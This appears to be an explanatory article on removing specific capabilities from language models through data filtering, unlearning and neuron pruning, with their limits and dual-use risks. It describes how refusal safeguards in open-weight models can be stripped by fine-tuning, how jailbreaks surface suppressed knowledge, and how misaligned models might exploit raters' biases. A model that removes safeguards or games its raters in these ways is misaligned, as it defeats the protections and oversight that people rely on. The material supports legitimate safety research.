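# Removing specific capabilities from language models: safety, interpretability and dual use

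## What it means to remove a capability

Capability removal means changing a language model, or the way developers train it, so that it lacks a chosen skill or body of knowledge but keeps its other abilities. A developer might want a model that writes good English but no computer code, or one that can tutor a biology student but can't help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Most of the interest comes from AI safety. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, use many of the same techniques to find out where a model stores its abilities. People can also use these techniques to remove the safeguards that keep a model from helping with harm.

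### From text to prediction

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, according to the page *LLMs* in an introductory Google course. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design Google introduced in 2017.

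*Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, by Lee and Trott, describes how a language model processes text. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. In a sentence about John and his bank, for example, it adds information from the vector for "John" to the vector for "his". The feed-forward step processes each vector separately. Its neurons, small mathematical functions that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, respond to patterns in the vector and add information to it. Lee and Trott's example, the largest version of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, has 96 layers, with 49,152 neurons in the hidden part of each feed-forward step.

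A language model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that determine how strongly each input to each function counts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, over hundreds of billions of words, and each time adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Activations are the values that neurons produce while the model processes a particular text, so they differ from one prompt to the next. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, so removing a capability requires changing the weights or preventing them from encoding it during training.

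Researchers at Brown University did a small version of this with GPT-2, an older model. When they asked it for the capital of Poland, its best guess changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at the 20th of its 24 layers. They then disabled the feed-forward part of that layer to see what would change, a method called ablation, and the model no longer answered "Warsaw". The answer came back when they put the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" at the start of the prompt, probably because the attention step could copy it from there. A model that has lost a fact can still use it when a user supplies it. The layer had added a vector that leads from countries to their capitals, and the same vector turned China into Beijing, so disabling the layer presumably made the model somewhat worse at naming other capitals too.

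How precisely someone can remove a capability depends on how well the model separates the things it has learned, and opinion on this is shifting. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons directly, whereas the older view held that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so readable neurons help more with finding a fact than with removing it cleanly.

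### Knowledge, skills and dispositions

A developer may want to remove knowledge (such as facts about how a virus infects cells), a skill (such as writing working code) or a disposition (such as the willingness to comply with any request). Research on evaluation similarly distinguishes capabilities from "propensities", which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

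Skills look harder to remove than facts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that knowledge is typically localized, whereas capabilities emerge when many pieces of knowledge interact, often across subjects, and so spread more widely through the weights. It is also hard to identify the training examples that produced a skill. But Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons for a single fact, so facts are probably spread out too, only less than skills.

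A model's disposition can change while its knowledge and skill stay the same. A chatbot that declines to explain how a poison works may contain the same chemical knowledge as one that explains it, and a model that doesn't refuse may still be unable to help. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore think developers should keep two goals separate. Alignment means making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying hard to get around them.

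### Suppression and removal

Suppose a baker has promised her employer never to give away the recipe for the house bread. She declines when asked, but she still knows the recipe and might reveal it to a persistent friend or after changing employers. The cashier never learned the recipe and so can't reveal it. A customer who asks each of them once won't get the recipe from either, and can't tell which of them knows it.

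Suppression stops an ability from showing but leaves it in the model's weights, while removal aims to eliminate the ability itself. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually counts as suppression. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes the weights but targets only the model's outputs, so the model can learn to refuse without losing any of the underlying knowledge. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) cites jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, as evidence that the knowledge survives. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which classifies methods by their goals, also counts training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression.

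Other methods are harder to classify as removal or suppression. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to certain texts, as an attempt at removal, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list it as suppression. Ren and colleagues put techniques that locate and prune the relevant parameters under suppression, while Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to be more likely than other forms of control to eradicate a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after attempts to remove hazardous knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

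It may be better to think of removal as having levels, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) does. At the lowest level, the model merely produces no unwanted output under ordinary prompts. At higher levels, the knowledge is weaker but not entirely gone. At the highest level, the model has truly forgotten the knowledge, and even an attacker with full access to the weights could not recover it. The survey calls this last level an open challenge.

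Yoon and colleagues want a stricter standard for the word "unlearning". Under their definition, a model has unlearned *F*, a part of its training data *D*, if it is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between two distributions of possible models. In the approximate version of the definition, the distance between these distributions must not exceed a stated tolerance, *τ*.

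This target is clear, but safety often calls for a different one. "Forget bomb-making" states a policy without identifying a set of documents, so someone has to decide whether general chemistry goes as well. A model can also meet the strict standard and still be dangerous, because a correctly unlearned model should answer any dangerous question that a model trained without *F* could answer from the remaining data. Most safety work therefore uses "unlearning" more loosely, to mean altering a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or skills, whichever documents they came from. The comparison with a model that never saw the material is still useful.

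### Before, during and after training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to keep it out of the training data. Developers can filter a large collection of text, assemble a smaller one by hand, or generate artificial text on permitted subjects. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the data the most robust defence for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. But the filter has to catch almost every document that contributes to the capability. If it misses too many, the developer finds out after an expensive training run and has to pay for another.

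During training, developers can let sensitive texts change only certain weights, so that the sensitive knowledge collects in a known part of the model. They can later delete that part or withhold it from some users.

Once training is over, developers can try unlearning. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the texts to be forgotten less probable. On its own this tends to badly damage the model, so developers usually add a second term to protect its other capabilities. Ren and colleagues write the combined objective as *L* = *L*<sub>f</sub> + *λL*<sub>r</sub>, where *L*<sub>f</sub> drives the forgetting, *L*<sub>r</sub> penalises damage to other capabilities and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Another family of methods scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. All of these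 methods can be applied to an existing model, and they can often work with an incomplete set of examples, but the model has already learned the capability they are meant to remove.

Companies also put filters around a finished model to block certain questions or answers. The filters don't change the weights, so they can only suppress a capability, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

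### How to tell whether it worked

Most experiments use a forget set, the data on which performance should fall (such as computer code), and a retain set, the data on which it should stay the same (such as general prose). Separability is how far one ability can fall without others falling too. Pochinkov and Schoots measure it as the largest gap between the two drops in performance. If accuracy drops by 60 points on code and 10 on prose, the gap is 50. Separability depends on which abilities are being separated. They found it harder to separate the programming language Python from code in general than to separate code from other text.

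The choice of data matters as much as the method. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or a book when nobody knows which training documents are responsible. They concluded that the forget set determines both what a model can unlearn and what else is damaged. The retain set matters too, because damage to an ability it doesn't cover will go unnoticed.

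The basic test of removal is that performance on the forget set falls and stays low after further training, while performance on the retain set holds. A low score on the forget set is weak evidence by itself, because a model that declines every question about viruses will score zero even if it still knows virology. Testers therefore reword the questions or set new tasks that require the same ability.

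Further training is a harder test. If the ability is merely hidden, fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small amount of data, may bring it back. Recovery alone is weak evidence that the ability was hidden, since almost any model can learn virology from enough textbooks. Yoon and colleagues therefore want recovery tests to include a model that never had the knowledge, so that the speed of learning can be compared. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which fine-tuning on a small amount of benign, unrelated data was enough to restore the ability. These cases are especially strong evidence that it was hidden, because unrelated data could hardly have taught the missing material.

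Even a model that passes a removal test has only withstood the attempts made so far to recover the ability. Siddiqui and colleagues consider certifying that an ability is absent, rather than just not showing, an open problem. They add that a capable model may work out a missing piece from harmless facts it still has, so the danger can return even when the removal was real.

### Dual use

Something is dual-use if it can serve both protection and harm. In work on capability removal the term covers three separate worries.

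One risk is that people will use these methods to remove safeguards. Refusal is a learned behaviour that depends on the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can try to remove it. A model's tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill that removal takes. It matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't control what people do with the weights once they are public.

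Another risk is that someone will run a method in reverse to strengthen a skill. Pochinkov and Schoots warn that methods which remove skills by fine-tuning can typically strengthen them too, and a forget set of hazardous text would work equally well for teaching the model that material. They present pruning as safer because it isolates a skill without improving it, and they think it unlikely to produce a system more harmful than the original. This reasoning doesn't extend to refusal, because removing refusal makes a model more dangerous.

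Even when removal works as intended, the lost knowledge may have had good uses. Virology helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, and security professionals need to know about the same software flaws that attackers exploit. A model may also need such knowledge to operate safely. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new settings. They suggest making access depend on context, so that a trusted specialist could still draw on knowledge that other users can't reach. That would require keeping the knowledge in some version of the model and guarding it.

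## The arguments for making models less capable on purpose

Removing an ability can make a model lose useful knowledge, so supporters need to explain what removal offers that refusal training and filters don't. Three proposals give different answers. One would limit each model to the abilities its job requires, another would delete particular facts from the weights, and a third would set limits on ability that hold whatever the model's values are. They face much the same objections, and experiments can test several of the points in dispute.

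### Limiting a model to its job

Scoping a model means limiting it to the abilities that its intended use requires. A program that books hospital appointments needs to understand dates and write polite messages. It doesn't need to write malware, but if its developer built it on a general-purpose language model, it may well be able to. The argument for scoping runs:

1. A general-purpose model has many abilities that a given job doesn't require.
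2. Some of these could cause harm, and developers can't foresee every way this might happen.
3. An ability that a model lacks can't resurface.
4. So where mistakes would be costly, developers should remove the abilities that the job doesn't require.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, as giving models abilities almost indiscriminately. Later training mostly brings these abilities out in a form that people can use. The second premise is supported by experience, since jailbreaks and further training have repeatedly brought out abilities that developers had trained models not to show. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that removal leaves intact the abilities a model needs for its job.

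A developer can limit what a model can do by choosing what to keep and removing everything else, or by listing dangerous capabilities and removing those. Only the first approach protects against dangers that nobody has thought of, because someone has to think of a danger before listing it. Most removal methods start from such a list, in the form of a forget set, so the argument that removal protects against unforeseen harm supports them less than it might seem to.

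Scoping also suits narrow products better than general assistants, which are meant to do almost anything. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They point out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast either. In their view, these models are useful because they can generalise, and the same ability lets them behave in much the same way after a small, targeted change. This doesn't refute the argument for scoping the hospital program, but the developer of a general assistant still has to work from the list of dangers.

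### Deleting the facts that a harmful act requires

Fabien Roger points out in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that some harmful acts depend on specific information. A model that has lost this information can't reveal it to a malicious user, however clever the prompt. It also can't use the information itself, which matters if the model is misaligned (pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Refusal offers little protection in that case, because a model has no reason to refuse to carry out its own harmful plan.

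In Roger's example, a model with no knowledge of biology could not easily threaten people with bioweapons. The same argument applies to facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. Barez and colleagues also suggest removing some of this knowledge, because a misaligned model could exploit it, for instance by tailoring its answers to the known biases of the people who rate them.

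The argument also requires that the model can't work out the removed information again. Roger thinks this holds for biology, especially virology, and for most facts about the model's situation. Someone has to discover such facts by observation or experiment. But a model could probably rediscover known types of software flaw and known persuasion strategies, given enough time to think. The case for removal is therefore stronger for virology than for hacking.

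Roger also names two limits of removal. It can't stop people from misusing knowledge that the model is allowed to keep, so a model that helps students with hacking competitions can help criminals with the same techniques. It also can't stop a model from rediscovering a removed fact or reading it in the prompt. Roger expects the second problem to grow as models become more powerful, and doesn't think removal would constrain a radically superintelligent system. Models have become much better at reasoning since 2024, so they can probably rediscover more facts already.

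Nobody can trick a model into using knowledge it lacks. But many models now come with tools, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval. A developer who removes virology knowledge from the weights and then connects the model to a search engine also has to guard against misuse of the search engine.

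### Setting limits that don't depend on values

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that some abilities need an absolute prohibition as a backstop for when alignment fails. They reject the view, which they call "Alignment Sufficiency", that a fully aligned model needs no limits on its abilities because it would hold back when it should. An aligned model relies on context, they argue, and users can lie about it. Users can't get a dangerous procedure by lying to a model that is unable to explain it. The limit also holds if training has given the model the wrong values.

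A fixed limit that applies no matter who is asking seems right for information that nobody should get from a chatbot. Proponents give the example of detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. For most knowledge, though, it matters who is asking, and a fixed limit shuts out honest researchers along with liars.

The argument also supports limiting abilities in general more than it supports removing them. Siddiqui and colleagues count both inhibiting and erasing an ability as capability control, and they recommend combining control of the training data, changes to the weights and filters around the finished model. Filters might be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers. But users of an open-weight model can run it without the filters, so the limit has to be in the weights, and in that case the argument supports removal.

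Safety training often makes models somewhat worse at other tasks. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of this loss comes from restricting capabilities rather than from alignment, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests. But over-refusal is a side effect of suppressing capabilities, so it is little evidence of how much removing them would harm performance on other tasks.

### Useful and harmful knowledge overlap

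Critics doubt that a dangerous ability can be removed from a large model without damaging its general reasoning, because the knowledge involved is so interconnected. Cooper and colleagues accept that some data is dangerous enough to remove on its own, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, and removing all high school chemistry would go much too far.

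Researchers can measure how much two subjects overlap. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and treated biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens in the training text, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model then did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects held up.

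Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens rather than whole documents did less damage to a model's ability in biology for the same loss in medicine. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's.

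So removal can work despite overlap, at least for medicine and biology in fairly small models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. A more precise classifier wouldn't help much there, because attackers and defenders often need the same facts.

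Cooper and colleagues also object that harm depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose someone has a recipe for a toxic molecule but is stuck on one step. If the model explains a single chemical reaction, which is innocuous by itself, that person can get past the step. Removing every recipe from the model would not have prevented this.

Siddiqui and colleagues reply to critics that removal is worth doing even if it only makes misuse harder, since most attackers have limited resources. That is a reasonable standard, and it means judging removal by how much harder it makes misuse rather than by whether it prevents misuse entirely. But removal hinders a beginner who needs the whole procedure much more than someone who is missing one step, so it may do the least to slow down the people closest to causing serious harm.

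### A model may rebuild what it has lost

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that rebuilds a way of exploiting a software flaw by combining basic programming concepts.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. Suppose a model has forgotten that Wyatt is Camila's child, but still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier and that Camila's husband is Xavier. Under the rules they used for family relationships, the forgotten fact follows from the other two. Wu and colleagues say that a model has "deeply" unlearned a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts it has lost and *R* the rules of deduction. Then deep unlearning of a fact *k* requires that

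*k* ∉ Ω(*K* − *U*, *R*),

where Ω stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four language models, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. The methods could remove a target fact without much other damage. But when the aim was also to prevent a single fact from being deduced from other facts, the methods either left enough information to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on the larger models.

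A natural reply is to remove some of the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to do this with as little damage as possible. Their example is a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. A deduction needs every fact in its chain, so they define the strength of a chain *P* as the model's confidence in its weakest fact:

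*C*(*P*) = min *u*(*t*), taken over the facts *t* in *P*,

where *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in the fact *t*. Removing one fact is therefore enough to break a chain. Their method searches the model for chains that lead to the target and discards those that don't really support it. It then picks the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost, counting a fact as more costly to lose the more confident the model is in it. In tests on two models, of 27 and 31 billion parameters, removing these facts made the targets much harder to infer than removing the targets alone. It also did less damage than removing all the supporting facts.

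The method can only break the chains of deduction it finds, which is a serious limitation when the target is dangerous. It also makes the problem of overlap worse, because the model has to lose a harmless fact about Ron and Ginny's father to forget that they are siblings, and it might have to lose some ordinary chemistry to forget how to make a toxic molecule. Family trees are also an easy case, because a few dozen rules cover all the deductions, and nobody has a similar list of rules for designing a weapon.

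Roger's distinction may be a better reply where it applies. If a fact came from an experiment, a model may be unable to work it out from school science, however many chains of reasoning it has. Siddiqui and colleagues would rely on filters around the model to catch harmful answers that it could reach by reasoning.

### Defenders lose the ability too

A company could make different versions of a model for different work, so that vaccine developers and security professionals keep the capabilities they need. Roger would remove knowledge of software flaws from most models but keep it in those used for cybersecurity, and a company could restrict access to those versions. This works less well for open-weight models, because the company can't control who downloads which version. A security team that relies on an open-weight model without this knowledge would have to find it elsewhere or train it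 back in.

A related worry is that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new questions of both kinds, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused health questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model made by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

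Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. A drawback is that the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for different parts of the removed subject.

Rathi and Radford's experiment resolves the worry about refusal, but not the worry that a model will fail to avoid security flaws it no longer knows about. They tested only whether the model could refuse questions, which is a different skill from noticing a danger.

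### Absence is hard to verify

Verifying that an ability is gone is hardest for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate their worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Cooper and colleagues point out that many evaluations use multiple-choice questions, which can't show what a model would do with extra information from a user in an open-ended conversation.

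Roger replies that it is fairly easy to check whether facts, at least, have been removed, because a tester can retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and see whether unrelated ones come back. Skills are harder to check this way, since practicing one part of a skill can teach another.

Casper and colleagues don't expect any safeguard to be permanent. Enough further training on enough data can undo all of them, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. If so, developers need to estimate how much work it would take to restore an ability and compare that with what a likely attacker could manage, rather than prove that the ability is gone forever. This is still difficult, because a new method of attack can reduce the work needed after the weights are public. But refusal training has the same problem, so the difficulty of verification isn't a reason to prefer refusal training to removal.

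### Many dangerous skills have no clean dataset

A developer can find virology textbooks and journals and remove them from the training data, but there is no equivalent collection for manipulation. People flatter, mislead and pressure each other in novels, emails and court records, and a model trained without any of this would understand people poorly.

The evidence so far fits this worry. Casper and colleagues review experiments and conclude that filtering out data on entire domains of science or engineering can build durable safeguards into a model. Filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, or for niche science topics didn't have the same effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast between complex scientific domains and toxicity, based partly on the same studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more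 effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Rathi and Radford's work suggests why filtering training data may work better for medical knowledge than for toxicity. Much of medicine has its own vocabulary, which a filter can remove. Toxic writing mostly uses words that also appear in harmless writing, so a model trained on filtered data still learns the words and misses only examples of their toxic use. Some earlier studies found that filtering out toxic writing made models worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond well to it.

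Roger is more hopeful about skills, because most of them depend on information that a developer could in principle remove. A model needs to know Python's syntax to write Python, and current models need to have learned certain patterns to write a recursive function, which calls itself. This is plausible for programming, but it is much less clear what a model would have to forget to become bad at manipulation but stay good at noticing when someone is manipulating a user. For skills like that, removal doesn't look like a substitute for alignment.

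### Which claims experiments can test

Experiments can't fully settle, for example, whether a lower risk of a biological attack is worth some loss to vaccine research, because that is partly a question of values. But the arguments also depend on empirical claims, and experimental results could count against each of them.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Current methods remove abilities rather than hide them | The ability returns after much less training than a model that never had it would need |
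| Developers can remove a harmful ability at little cost to useful ones | Scores in neighbouring subjects fall almost as far as scores in the target subject |
| A model can't rebuild the missing ability | The model solves the forbidden tasks by reasoning from knowledge it kept |
| Removal makes misuse much more expensive | People restore the ability with little data, computing or skill |
| Removal still works in larger models | The protection weakens, or the side effects grow, as models get bigger |

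## Pruning away the ability to write code

In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make language models worse at code without making them worse at everything else. Their method, selective pruning, finds the neurons that matter more for code than for other text and disables them. They hoped it would eventually work on harmful skills such as manipulation. They started with coding because it is a common, powerful skill with excellent datasets, and because research on it carries little risk.

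Engineers usually prune a model to make it smaller or cheaper to run, so they remove the parts that matter least. Pochinkov and Schoots instead removed parts that are very important to one task but much less important to others. They pruned whole neurons rather than individual weights because they also wanted to know whether different skills depend on different neurons.

### Choosing the neurons

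On most inputs, most neurons in a model's feed-forward layers have an activation at or near zero. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as the default, and judge a neuron's importance to a dataset by how its activations depart from zero on that data. They tried four measures of importance, where *z* is the neuron's activation on one token:

- *I*<sub>freq</sub> is the share of tokens on which *z* is above zero.
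- *I*<sub>abs</sub> is the mean of |*z*|, the size of the activation regardless of its sign.
- *I*<sub>rms</sub> is the square root of the mean of *z*², which gives more weight to large activations.
- *I*<sub>std</sub> is the standard deviation of *z*.

The standard deviation is included because a neuron whose activation never changes carries no information, however large that activation is. The mean absolute activation, *I*<sub>abs</sub>, worked most reliably, and the main results use it.

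Importance to code isn't enough to justify pruning a neuron, since the model may need the same neuron for ordinary prose. Each neuron *n* therefore gets a score that compares the two:

Score(*n*) = *I*(*D*<sub>forget</sub>, *n*) / (*I*(*D*<sub>retain</sub>, *n*) + *ε*)

Here *D*<sub>forget</sub> is the forget set, *D*<sub>retain</sub> is the retain set, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

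Suppose *ε* is 0.01 and neuron A has a mean absolute activation of 0.9 on code and 0.1 on general text. Its score is 0.9 / 0.11, or about 8.2. If neuron B has mean absolute activations of 2.0 and 1.6, its score is 2.0 / 1.61, or about 1.2. The method prunes A first, even though B is more active on code, because removing B would do much more damage to the model's performance on general text.

The ratio can be high even for a neuron that is barely active. A third neuron with an activation of 0.02 on code and zero on text would score 2, ahead of B. The score also doesn't account for what happens to a neuron's output later in the network, so a very active neuron might have little effect on the answer.

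Pochinkov and Schoots ran the model on samples of both datasets, scored every feed-forward neuron and pruned the 2% with the highest scores. They then measured the damage, recalculated the scores on the pruned model and pruned again. Recalculating helps because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a disabled part, but it worked only slightly better than pruning the same number of neurons at once. After 50 steps no feed-forward neurons were left. A developer would stop much earlier, for example when performance on general text had fallen by a set amount. The method involves no training, and all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

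### What the models lost

The forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. Accuracy is how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

When OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, was pruned until its accuracy on code fell by about 80%, its accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Stopping earlier reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Later pruning therefore did more damage to general text for each point of code accuracy lost, as one would expect if the method removes the most specialised neurons first and then has to prune neurons that both kinds of text need.

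Neither stopping point would satisfy a developer who wanted a safe and useful model. One causes a 20% loss on general text, which is a lot. The other harms general text less, but the model keeps about two thirds of its accuracy on code. Still, the experiment shows that some neurons matter much more for code than for other text, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

Next-token accuracy is also an indirect measure of programming ability. One wrong token can break a program, so a model may become useless to a programmer well before its accuracy reaches zero. A model could also lose accuracy by forgetting how code is laid out, because much of any code file is spaces, brackets and stock phrases. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

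They also pruned neurons in the attention layers. The table gives separability, the largest gap between the two falls in accuracy.

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward pruning was clearly more selective in three of the four models. In Pythia, there was no real difference, and its feed-forward result was the worst.

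Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains this. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step of training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Skills were easier to separate in the three models trained with dropout than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would produce backup neurons. They propose that dropout makes neurons more specialised, and that using it on attention neurons might make those easier to prune selectively.

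The evidence for this idea is thin, because the four models differ in training data and design as well as in their use of dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots didn't train the same model with and without it. The idea is still attractive because it would let developers prepare a model for capability removal while training it.

### Making models less toxic

The same method can target a disposition, such as toxicity. Pochinkov and Schoots used online comments that people had rated as toxic or civil, and pruned the neurons that were more active on the toxic ones. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, reduced the share of generated comments that a classifier marked as toxic from 3.5% to 0.3%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5.

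Pruning 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, reduced toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. These are good results, but the models rarely produced toxic comments to begin with, and each test used a single prompt.

A second pruning step of the same size left Llama 2 unusable, with an MMLU score of zero and a perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the step removed a few feed-forward neurons that the rest of the model depended on. The model still produced no comments above the toxicity threshold, so the second step would also have looked successful to someone who checked only the forget set.

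### Whether the ability comes back

Selective pruning works only when a dataset captures the skill, so it can't yet be used to remove manipulation. Pochinkov and Schoots also didn't test how much retraining it would take to restore coding, because retraining large models is expensive. Their most important hypothesis, that pruning removes a behaviour rather than masking it, therefore remains untested.

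Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) retrained smaller models after pruning a simpler ability. They first trained three models to pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text, then pruned the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a combined measure of how many names the model finds and how many of its answers are right, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

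The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

So pruning doesn't stop a model from relearning an ability, even when half the neurons are gone. It's less clear whether any of the ability had survived the pruning, because Lo and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on the same task it had lost, and the intact model had originally needed only three passes through the training data to learn it. Their method for finding the neurons linked to a concept also worked unevenly. In DistilGPT2, pruning half the neurons at random did more damage than pruning the half linked to place names.

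Yoon and colleagues' comparison with a model that never had the skill matters because an otherwise competent model can learn a missing skill surprisingly fast. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without any examples of replies to check. When they added the missing training, the most advanced of these models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a warm-up phase. A pruned model that recovers a skill a hundred times faster than an untrained one may therefore have kept none of it.

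In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found better evidence that pruning can leave a skill behind, though in toy networks. They took networks that had each learned two separate logic puzzles and pruned them to keep only one. Brief further training could often restore part of the ability to solve the other, though how much varied between networks. This training was too short to teach the puzzle from scratch, so some of what the network had learned about it must have survived the pruning. They also tried training the network on the wanted puzzle before pruning, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. In the example they illustrate, this robustly removed the ability to solve the unwanted puzzle.

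*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports similar evidence from a large model, though it aimed to keep coding and discard other abilities. The model was a mixture of experts, so its feed-forward layers consisted of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passed through only a few of them. When researchers kept a quarter of the experts, perplexity on general text rose from 5.2 to 30.9. They then fine-tuned the model on coding answers without changing the remaining experts, and perplexity fell to 9.4. Coding answers are unlikely to teach a model general prose, so much of the model's ability to predict general text had probably survived the pruning.

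The ability may persist because the pruned model keeps most of its original weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a way around this for models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic through further training rather than pruning. These models quickly relearned what they had lost. A new model trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned one behaved the same way but relearned substantially more slowly. Adding this step after pruning might make the removal more durable, but it would require training another model.

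### Pruning newer models

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) got worse results from selective pruning when they used it as a baseline in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, on four models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. It could remove grade-school maths and keep Python, but when they tried to remove Python and keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of the neurons pruned. This is probably because the two skills share neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots had an easier task because they were separating code from general text, which has less in common with code than maths does.

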